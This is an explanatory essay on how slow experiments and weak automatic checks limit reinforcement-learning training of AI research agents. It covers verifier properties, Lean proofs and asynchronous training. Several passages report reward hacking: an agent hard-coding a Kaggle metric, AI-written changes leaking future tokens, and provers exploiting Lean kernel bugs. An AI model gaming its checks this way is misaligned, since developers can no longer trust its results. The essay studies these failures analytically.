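# Slow feedback and weak verifiability in machine learning research as limits on training research agents

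## Reinforcement learning, machine learning research and the argument that connects them

Machine learning research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing training methods, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI companies already use their own models for much of this work, mostly the coding, and some want to automate the rest. OpenAI has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025.

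A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets machine learning experiments over many steps. These agents have a mixed record. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. Agents have done much better on tasks with a clear numerical target. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that the best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the experimental computing of the best human experts to reach the same score.

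A popular explanation for this difference is the way developers train these systems. Models learn a skill quickly when a computer can score their attempts. Such scores are plentiful in code and mathematics but mostly unavailable in research. If this explanation is right, AI that can replace research scientists should arrive well after AI that can replace programmers. The length of that delay matters a great deal to forecasts of AI progress, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development.

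### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. An action can be a single token or a whole computer program, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It ends in a reward, which is a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average reward.

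*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a model to reason, describes a fairly simple version of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores them, either by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one or by running code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average of the 16 rewards from that answer's reward and dividing the difference by the rewards' standard deviation.

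Suppose there are four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. A gradient step, which is a small change to the parameters, then makes the tokens of the correct answer a little more probable and those of the wrong answers a little less probable, in proportion to the advantages. DeepSeek's algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalizes drift away from an earlier copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new questions.

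If all four answers had been wrong, or all four correct, every reward would have equalled the average, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. So the method needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right and a way to check which answers are correct.

The reward applies to the whole answer, so if a correct answer contains a bad step, training reinforces the bad step too. Credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure, happens here only through repetition, because bad steps turn up more often in failures than in successes over many rollouts. This takes many rollouts. DeepSeek's run used 512 per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Over that run, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

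Human graders could not plausibly have marked 5.3 million answers as training went along. A verifier is any procedure that scores an attempt without a human judging it, and a verifiable reward is one that a verifier computes. Speed is clearly one of the things that make a verifier good enough to train on. DeepSeek held back from large-scale RL on software engineering because the evaluations took too long to run, and it reported no large improvement in that area. Developers have evidently overcome that obstacle since. By early 2026, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI agents had completed some easily checked software projects that would take people months or years.

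The reward is always a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what they meant the score to measure. For example, Yang and colleagues trained agents on contests from the machine learning site Kaggle. In one contest, the task was to find the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment, and the score was the phrase's overlap with a reference phrase. The agent should have trained a model to do this, but it settled on writing the overlap formula into its program and searching the test input for the best phrase, without any machine learning.

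*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to real research, in which AI systems were asked for ways to improve the training of a small language model. Several times in early development, their proposed changes to the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, leaked information about future tokens. A model with access to the next token can predict it very well without being a better language model. The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting the evaluation so that the model had to predict one token at a time.

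### The stages of a research project

There is no agreed list of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* sorts the work into six areas, including communication and reading other people's papers, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks it into more than sixty tasks. Toner and colleagues divide it more coarsely between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprises, and research engineers, who write and fix the code and keep the runs going. To ask where scores exist, five stages are enough: choosing a problem, designing an experiment, implementing it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next.

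Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that language models would learn more from the same data if they saw the easy documents first and the hard ones last. There is no score for her choice of this problem over dozens of others. If the idea is valuable, its value will show up in some future large model, mixed with the effects of many other changes.

She designs the experiment around small models because large ones cost too much to train just to test a hunch. Each will have 124 million parameters and train for 25 minutes, the scale Si and colleagues used. This is a proxy experiment, a small run meant to predict the result of a larger one. She also has to decide what counts as an easy document and how many times to repeat each run. No program can grade these choices in advance, and even a badly designed experiment will produce numbers.

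Most of the scores come from implementation. Tests can confirm that the code runs, the sorting works, and both versions train on the same documents. When the runs finish, each model gets a validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not trained on. For example, the models trained on sorted data might average 3.24 and those trained on shuffled data 3.26.

That number measures how well the models predict the validation text, not whether her conclusion is right. The sorting may really help, or the difference may be luck. Her sorting may also have happened to put clean, encyclopedic text at the end, so that the models finished training on material that resembled the validation text. In that case the loss would be accurate even though the idea is worthless. She has to devise another experiment herself to tell these explanations apart.

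Then she can run that extra check, try the idea on a large model, or drop it. Trying it on a large model may take weeks and cost a lot of money. If she drops it, she never learns whether it would have worked, so wrongly abandoning a good idea produces no reward for a training algorithm to use. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that an agent has no metric to optimize when it must decide what evidence would settle a question or recognize that an approach has failed.

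These unscored stages depend on what is usually called research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish experimental taste, the part of this skill that is still needed when someone else has chosen the problem. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, has a similar category called tactical taste. Redwood Research uses "taste" more loosely to mean good judgement in any case that isn't straightforward, including software design. On that definition coding needs taste too, which makes automated coding and automated research harder to distinguish.

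### The argument in five premises

At the Georgetown workshop, people who expected rapid automation and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. One group saw a bottleneck where the other saw a source of future growth. It therefore helps to decide beforehand what would count against each of the argument's five steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. Recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from fast, cheap, accurate checks. DeepSeek's result is the plainest support. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes how theorem-proving systems train with a proof checker in the loop, and argues that agents for open-ended research inherited the general toolkit without the checking. Redwood Research thinks checks help twice, since an agent can also test and repair its own work while doing a task. The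 premise would be wrong if some other property of these tasks explained the gains. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests one: large software projects are easy to break up and delegate. If that is the main cause, AI should do just as well on work that is easy to break up and hard to check. In *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the author searched transcripts of agents at work for properties that might explain their strengths, and found little or no support for any candidate, though the author mostly blames the limits of the data and the method.

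2. Research feedback is slow, noisy, tied to scale and often absent. "Tied to scale" means that a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. These are separate complaints, and any of them could turn out to be mild. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) puts the weight on delay, because the outcomes that reveal a good idea are sparse and come long after it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses absence: much AI safety research concerns future systems, so nobody has a ground truth to score it against. To refute this premise, someone would have to show that most decisions in real projects can get an accurate score within hours, from small experiments whose results hold up at large scale. High benchmark scores are not enough, since benchmark designers tend to pick tasks with clear goals and quick feedback. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*,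 from a group that tests AI systems, acknowledges this about its own tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge it about theirs.

3. No substitute will fill the gap soon. The candidates include training on the parts of research that do have scores, imitation learning from recorded expert behaviour, AI judges that have learned to recognize good work, and methods that learn from very few rewards. One success would sink this premise, namely an agent that, after such training, gets much better at open-ended projects for which nobody wrote a score. Taste might also improve as a by-product of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Redwood Research guesses that this already accounts for most of the progress in fields without heavy RL, but that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. And some of the gap may be an illusion.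 The author of *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models spanning three years to reproduce an AI safety experiment, then counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed outright, yet the count had been climbing since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that a verifier would have had nothing to grade, and in 2023 the task would have looked unverifiable. Some research tasks may look that way now for the same reason.

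4. Automating research requires the skill that this leaves untrained. A lot depends on what "automating" means here. Replacing every human researcher probably does take research taste, but making research much faster might not. The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed regarded hypotheses and planning as vital, but seemed to spend relatively little time on them, and all of them expected engineering to be the main driver of automation over the next five years. Redwood Research thinks that very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed things up a lot. Against this stands Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science: if you speed up only some parts of a process, the remaining parts come to set the pace. The premise would be false if agents with mediocre taste could run a whole research programme as well as good human researchers do, perhaps by substituting huge numbers of cheap experiments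 for judgement.

5. So automated research will come well after automated coding. Testing this takes two milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group, uses the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's corresponding milestone for research is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A gap of several years between the two would bear the argument out, and a gap of a few months would refute it. The conclusion could fail even if research feedback is every bit as poor as the argument supposes, because automated coding might speed up the search for ways round the problem. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario of this kind, in which some parts of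 research resist automation at first and then give way quickly because progress as a whole has accelerated.

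## What makes a result automatically checkable

The argument's first premise is that recent gains came from checks that are fast, cheap and accurate, but a check can have one of these properties without the others. AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is the best-known attempt to say what a good check needs. It starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

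Wei calls the resulting conclusion "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. People can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or good tests for code.

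The evidence for the law is fairly thin. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there is little to compare these successes with. The law is also not much help with problems that a model never gets right, since the model can't learn from identical scores. Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems to get a graded score. This is enough to rank two models, but not to tell which of two failed attempts at the same problem came closer.

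Wei's list leaves out gaming, which low noise doesn't rule out, because a check can be accurate before training and useless afterwards. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a coding task, 10 are right and pass the tests, 89 are wrong and fail, and one is wrong but passes because of a gap in the tests. The tests are 99% accurate on these attempts, but training rewards the wrong attempt that passed as much as each right one. If the gap is easier to exploit than the task is to solve, the model may end up exploiting it every time, and the same tests would then be wrong about every attempt.

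In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that what developers can observe during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the answers, which requires another way to check whether those answers are correct.

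A fuller definition therefore has six properties: an agreed criterion of success, speed, low cost, low noise, a graded score and resistance to gaming. Low cost replaces Wei's condition that many checks can run at once, since meeting that condition mostly requires paying for more machines. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), for example, the AI chip generated each proof step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for an ordinary processor to check it. *RLVP* recommends running many checkers alongside each chip.

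### Four checks compared

A proof checker comes closest to having all six properties. The most relevant one here is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. Lean's kernel, the program that checks these proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from the rules.

The kernel sometimes has bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had made it with AI assistance, and it exploited a flaw in the kernel. The flaw could have let through a false proof of any theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report of it.

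In September the developers closed three more such holes, which OpenAI's internal models had found. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), these holes matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, because exploiting them takes a deliberately constructed input. A model in training is an untrusted source because it is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, that passed only because of a bug in older versions of Lean.

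Still, these failures are rare, and developers can repair each one once they know about it. Anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could find the cheat, according to *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug*, though its author is betting that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A person has to read the statement to check that, but this is much less work than reading the proof. For one release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

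Unit tests are a weaker check. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A failure reveals a fault, but a pass is little evidence that the program handles untested inputs correctly. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checks one-sided, because they can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot certify good ones.

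Peer review, at the other extreme, can in principle assess anything in a paper, including whether the question was worth asking, but each submission takes hours of a reviewer's time. Martin Monperrus notes that AI can now generate a full paper in minutes, and advises never relying on limited checking capacity to review unlimited output.

| Property | Proof checker | Unit test suite | Validation loss at a fixed budget | Peer review of a paper |
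|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed criterion | Yes, once people accept the formal statement | Yes, for the behaviour the tests cover | Yes, for predicting this text with this much computing | Only partly: reviewers weigh novelty, rigour and importance differently |
| Speed | Often seconds | Usually seconds to minutes, longer for big projects | As long as the training run takes | Hours of reading and often months of waiting |
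| Cost per check | Low | Low, after someone has written the tests | One training run | Hours of expert time |
| Noise | Almost none | Low, apart from behaviour the tests miss | Some, from random variation between runs | High: reviewers often disagree |
| Graded score | No | Partly, as the share of tests passed | Yes | Roughly, on a short scale |
| Resistance to gaming | High, apart from occasional kernel bugs | Low if the tests have gaps | Low unless the evaluation is locked | Mixed: people can spot new tricks, but polished writing can sway them |

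### Four hard cases

A training speed record is among the most checkable results in machine learning research. Contestants train a small language model until it reaches a fixed validation loss, and the fastest wins. Everyone agrees on the target, and the time is a graded score. An entry can reach the target through a lucky run, so the organizers need several runs of each. They also have to lock the evaluation, or an entry might win by leaking future tokens, as the AI-written changes did in Si and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the record only shows that the method is fast for that model and that target, not that it would help a much larger model.

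Claims about how a network works internally are harder to check automatically. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons detects French text, and she switches them off. If the model still handles French as well as before, that counts against her explanation. If its French gets worse, the neurons may detect French, or they may do something more general that the model needs for French. Her experiment is therefore another one-sided check. It could still help train a model to avoid explanations that fail, but rewarding complete explanations would require an agreed standard of completeness, which the field doesn't have.

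Tests on today's models can only partly check whether a safety method will work on future models. Failure is evidence against the method, but success doesn't establish that it will keep working, because the concern is usually that more capable models will behave differently.

A formal proof wouldn't close this gap by itself. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, a proof that a system is safe is a proof about a mathematical model of it. The proof applies to the real system only if the model includes everything the system can do, which is an empirical claim. *Who Watches the Watchers* gives a small example. The program lean-zip has Lean proofs that its compression and decompression work correctly, but a bad file could still crash it because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads file headers.

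The last case is code that passes its tests but that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, would not merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how common this is. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests of a popular benchmark, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement was quite noisy. After adjusting for that, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

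*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what tests miss. The task was to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of multi-line warnings through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

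### What mathematics and coding show about the first premise

Recent results in mathematics fit the premise well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, 14 others had needed repairs, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

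In November, OpenAI's AI also solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that Lean checked the proof. Another result, also with a Lean proof, shows that the standard way of computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, uses more operations than necessary. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked that proof.

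These results show that AI is very strong in a field with excellent checks, but they are weaker evidence that the checks made it strong. A certificate produced after a discovery doesn't show that the model learned from such certificates. More than half of the October results had no complete certificate, so the model could also write good proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a kernel can't check. Training on problems with known answers might have taught it to write such proofs, but the skill would have had to spread well beyond the format of the check.

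AI has had similar successes in coding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that, in a test by the payments company Stripe, Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. O'Connell (2026) found in *MirrorCode* that AI can also rebuild entire programs without seeing their source code. In that task, the rebuilt program can be checked against the original's behaviour.

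But coding also has parts that are hard to check, and models have improved at those too. FrontierCode, the benchmark that included the warning-message task, is meant to grade whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Its developer, the AI coding company Cognition, recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may touch, or require the agent's own tests to fail on the original, broken code, which shows that they detect the bug. For style and design, a language model compares the patch with written instructions. The maintainers mark some criteria as essential, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero.

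Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the score on FrontierCode rose from 13.4% to 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests alone, it rose from 69.2% to 80.3%. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing the sizes of these gains means little, but merge quality clearly improved. It is still far from solved, since the best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version with more requirements left out of the instructions.

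Older METR data suggest the same thing. Test scores and maintainers' approval both rose, whereas approval should have stayed flat if models were improving only at what tests can measure. Approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

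Skill in the untested parts of coding may have spread from the tested parts or come from pretraining. In that case, the first premise overstates how much checks matter. Alternatively, developers may have found ways to score quality and trained on those scores. That would preserve the first premise but weaken the third, that no substitute for a natural verifier will arrive soon.

At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. Lu and colleagues also found the written criteria much harder to protect against loopholes than tests. Each task's author had to act as a lazy or adversarial programmer and try to pass with a bad solution. Maintainers can write and check these criteria because they already know what a good patch for their project looks like. Someone writing criteria for an unanswered research question can require careful work, but can't specify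 the answer because it isn't known yet.

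## Slow experiments and what they cost in training

Even when a program can score a research result, the score may take hours or days to arrive. Feedback latency is the time between an agent's action and the score that action earns, and in machine learning research most of it comes from waiting for experiments to run. A long experiment uses both computing power and time. A company can buy more computing power, but spreading a training run over more chips shortens it only up to a point, and a researcher still has to wait for a result before she can react to it. Jaffe and Sherburn make this distinction between computing power and time when they measure experimental taste. They point out that extra time lets a researcher use each result to plan the next experiment, whereas extra chips only let her try more things at once.

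Slow experiments also delay the reinforcement learning used to train research agents. Each gradient step changes the model, and in the simplest kind of training, the next step needs fresh rollouts from the changed model. The steps therefore run one after another, and each has to wait for the slowest rollout in the step before it.

How much this matters depends on how long the experiments take. Unit tests usually finish in seconds. Programs that prepare data, train a model and make predictions for a Kaggle contest took an average of 196 seconds in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The small language models in Si and colleagues' experiments trained for 25 minutes. An attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks can use 40 hours on a single chip, and training a frontier model can take months. The last column below gives the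 minimum time for 1,000 steps if each had to wait for one such result. The times for unit tests and frontier models are round figures.

| Source of the score | Time per result | 1,000 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| Kaggle-style program | 196 seconds | 2 days |
| Small language model | 25 minutes | 17 days |
| Long research task | 40 hours | 4.6 years |
| Frontier training run | 3 months | 250 years |

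### A worked example

Suppose a company trains an agent on tasks as long as Jaffe and Sherburn's. Each gradient step uses 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, and each rollout takes 40 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. One step uses 64 × 8 × 40 = 20,480 H100-hours, which cost about $51,000 at the $2.50 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn assume. A thousand steps would cost about $51 million. If each step can finish only after its 40-hour rollouts are complete, and the steps run one after another, they would take over four years.

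Money is probably not the obstacle, because leading AI companies can afford the sums involved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the H100 time for the 512,000 rollouts would cost $35 million to $48 million. Running the agent costs extra. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for the chip. At $282 each, the rollouts would cost about $144 million, although a company training its own model would not pay the public price to run it.

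The wait is a bigger problem, since a model that took four years to train would be obsolete long before training ended. The 40-hour figure may also be too low, because it counts only time when the chip is busy. Jaffe and Sherburn let attempts last up to 120 hours of wall-clock time, and the thousand steps would take almost 14 years if each lasted that long.

However, the agent may need fewer than a thousand steps. DeepSeek's run took 10,400, but Zhou and colleagues got useful results on Kaggle-style tasks in 100. At 40 hours each, 100 steps would take five and a half months and about $5 million of chip time, which a company might well consider worthwhile.

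### Overlapping the steps

Asynchronous training is the usual way to reduce the wait. The trainer updates the model with whichever rollouts have finished while others are still running. In the example, the company could run 4,096 rollouts at once instead of 512 and stagger their starts so that 512 finish every five hours. The thousand steps would then take about seven months. Total chip time would stay the same, because the company would use eight times as many chips for about an eighth as long.

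But a rollout that finishes now started 40 hours ago, and the trainer has updated the model eight times since. This number of updates is the lag. As a rough rule,

training time ≈ number of steps × length of a rollout ÷ lag,

so cutting the training time means learning from proportionally staler data. Old rollouts show what followed from an older model's choices. Training algorithms partly correct for this by giving more weight to tokens that the current model is more likely to choose than the older one was. The situations in the rollout are still the ones the older model got into, though, and the current model might never reach them.

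Training on stale data can make a run collapse. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems at several lags. Training was stable with no lag, but at a lag of 8 updates, reward and accuracy collapsed at about step 220 and never recovered. At lags of 16 and 32, the collapse came at around steps 150 and 130. Xu and colleagues attribute this to successive gradients pointing in much the same direction, which makes the model overshoot. Without lag, successive gradients are almost unrelated. The researchers' fix compares each gradient with the previous one, shrinks the part they share if the overlap is large, and skips the update if the overlap is extreme. With this fix, training stayed stable even at high lag.

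Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, instead ran only one rollout per task, so that no rollout had to wait for other attempts at the same task, and discarded any rollout whose tokens had become much more or less probable under the current model. Training was stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4, and for 1,450 updates of a larger model at a lag of about 8. So the seven-month version of the example looks feasible, at least if research tasks behave like the mathematics and tool-use tasks in these tests.

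They may not, because research rollouts are likely to be much longer. Hu and colleagues derive a limit on the error that remains after the correction for token probabilities:

error ≤ A × T² × κ

Here A is the largest possible advantage, T is the number of tokens in the rollout, and κ measures how far the current model has drifted from the older one, averaged over the tokens. With the same average drift, a rollout ten times as long has a limit on the error 100 times as high. This limit is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

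Rollouts that take uneven amounts of time are another problem for methods like DeepSeek's, which compare several attempts at the same task. *BRACE* (2026) points out that the trainer can't use any attempt in a group until the last one finishes, so the slowest determines how stale they all are. Discarding the stalest rollouts may disproportionately reject harder problems, because they take longer, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (2026). A research agent trained this way could get the least practice on hard tasks, where it needs practice most.

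### Why asynchronous training favours fast programs

Uneven run times also distort what the model learns, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained agents on Kaggle contests. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write a simple program that runs for 1 minute and a better one that runs for 10. For the first ten minutes, every result comes from a simple program. The model is updated as results arrive, so if those results are decent, it becomes more likely to write simple programs. Some of the slow programs hit the time limit and earn no reward. As the agent writes fewer slow programs, it has fewer chances to find out that they are better.

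Yang and colleagues express the bias as a formula. In a training period of length T, the number of finished attempts of kind x is about

n(x) ≈ π(x) × T ÷ Δt(x),

where π(x) is the probability that the agent chooses x and Δt(x) is the time x takes. In 100 minutes of machine time, that gives 50 simple programs and 5 better ones. Say the simple program has an advantage of +0.2 and the better one +1. The total push towards each is roughly the number of attempts times the advantage, so it is 50 × 0.2 = 10 for the simple program and 5 × 1 = 5 for the better one. Training favours the simple program even though the other has five times the advantage.

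Duration-aware gradients correct this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by the time it took. The simple program's total is then 50 × 0.2 × 1 = 10 and the better program's is 5 × 1 × 10 = 50, so the totals are again in the same 1:5 ratio as the advantages. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch's average to keep the updates from getting too large.

The formula assumes that half of the machine time goes to each kind of program. If each machine instead draws a new program at random whenever it finishes one, it will complete about as many slow programs as fast ones in the long run. The bias then comes from the time limit and from fast programs finishing first, and multiplying by duration could overcorrect for it.

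In the experiments, duration-aware gradients reduced the bias toward fast runs but did not remove it. On a text-classification contest, the agent trained with ordinary asynchronous training settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. With duration-aware gradients, the agent found gradient boosting, which is slower but scored higher. Average running times still tended to fall as training went on.

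Failures also waste more time when programs are slow, since a program that crashes while saving its predictions has run for nearly as long as one that works. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for progress. A separate copy of the model, which they did not train, inserted print statements into each program to mark when it had imported its libraries, loaded the data, built a model, trained it and run it on the test set. A complete failure scored −10, and each printed message added 0.1. A program that produced valid predictions got its contest score instead. The copy had to be separate because otherwise the agent could have learned to print the messages without doing the work. Average scores rose faster with partial credit, and fewer training runs failed to produce any valid program. But the messages only show that a program reached a stage, not that it did anything sensible there.

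With both changes, a model of 3 billion parameters beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% across 12 contests. Claude, which worked through an agent program but had no further training, scored higher on three. But Yang and colleagues chose contests for which the small model could already write at least one valid program in 128 tries. They also trained a separate model for each contest, for one to three days on eight chips, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to new tasks. The agent wrote each program in a single attempt, so it had no practice in planning a series of experiments.

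### Charging the agent for time

Duration-aware gradients are meant to make training indifferent to how long a program takes. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead make the agent pay for time. They replace the reward r with

r − ρ × δ,

where δ is the time the action took and ρ is an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per unit of time. In one of their simulations, a slow action earns 0.90 in 3 units of time and a fast one earns 0.50 in 1 unit. Training on reward alone favours the slow action. At a price of 0.50 per unit, the slow action is worth 0.90 − 1.50 = −0.60 and the fast one 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so the agent should choose the fast one. This makes sense if it can use the time it saves to earn more elsewhere.

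The deduction per unit of time should equal the best reward rate the agent could achieve, which nobody knows before training. Tian and Yang estimate a rate from past attempts and revise it as the agent improves. If a crash earned zero, a program that crashed on its first line would lose almost nothing for time and could outscore every genuine attempt, so they give each failure a penalty of −10 and apply the time deduction for the full time limit.

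On 22 Kaggle contests, this method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning within the same time budget, leaving out the contests with the largest and smallest improvements. In a contest to identify who wrote horror stories, for example, its program had a lower error than the ordinary agent's and ran in 5 seconds instead of 13. Tian and Yang also tested the method on the training speed record described earlier, where the target was a validation loss of 3.28. It beat the target by a margin 85.7% larger than the ordinary agent's. However, the trained model only proposed changes, and a stronger model wrote the code.

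Penalizing experiments for taking longer is reasonable when the goal is a good score soon. It is riskier in research, where a slow experiment may be useful for what can be learned from it rather than for its own score. The method can in principle credit an experiment for better attempts that come later. But in these tests each program's reward was based on its own performance, and none could run for more than 25 minutes.

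### Shrinking the tasks

Zhou and colleagues shortened the experiments themselves. They noticed that the running time of Kaggle-style programs depends mostly on dataset size, and the contests they started from averaged 4.09 million examples. Keeping only a small sample of each dataset would have changed the test sets and made the human leaderboard scores useless for comparison, so they had language models invent small tasks.

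One model extracts the structure of a real contest, such as the type of data and the number of categories. It then moves the task to a new subject, adds a difficulty, and sets a hidden rule that connects the data to the right answers. A second model writes a program that generates 50 to 200 examples from this rule and tests several standard methods on them. The methods' scores become the medal thresholds. A third model writes the scoring program, and a fourth writes the instructions. In one case, a contest about recognizing animals in photographs became a task about classifying road damage in blurred images, with only 147 images. An automatic check removed tasks whose thresholds were in the wrong order. The process produced 848 training tasks from 60 contests.

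The average program ran in 14 seconds on the small tasks, down from 196 on the originals. An agent could take up to 20 turns per rollout, and training lasted 100 steps. If every turn ran one program of average length, the total wait would be about eight hours on the small tasks and four and a half days on the originals. The real difference is probably larger, since each step lasts as long as its slowest rollout and the small tasks had a limit of 90 seconds per program.

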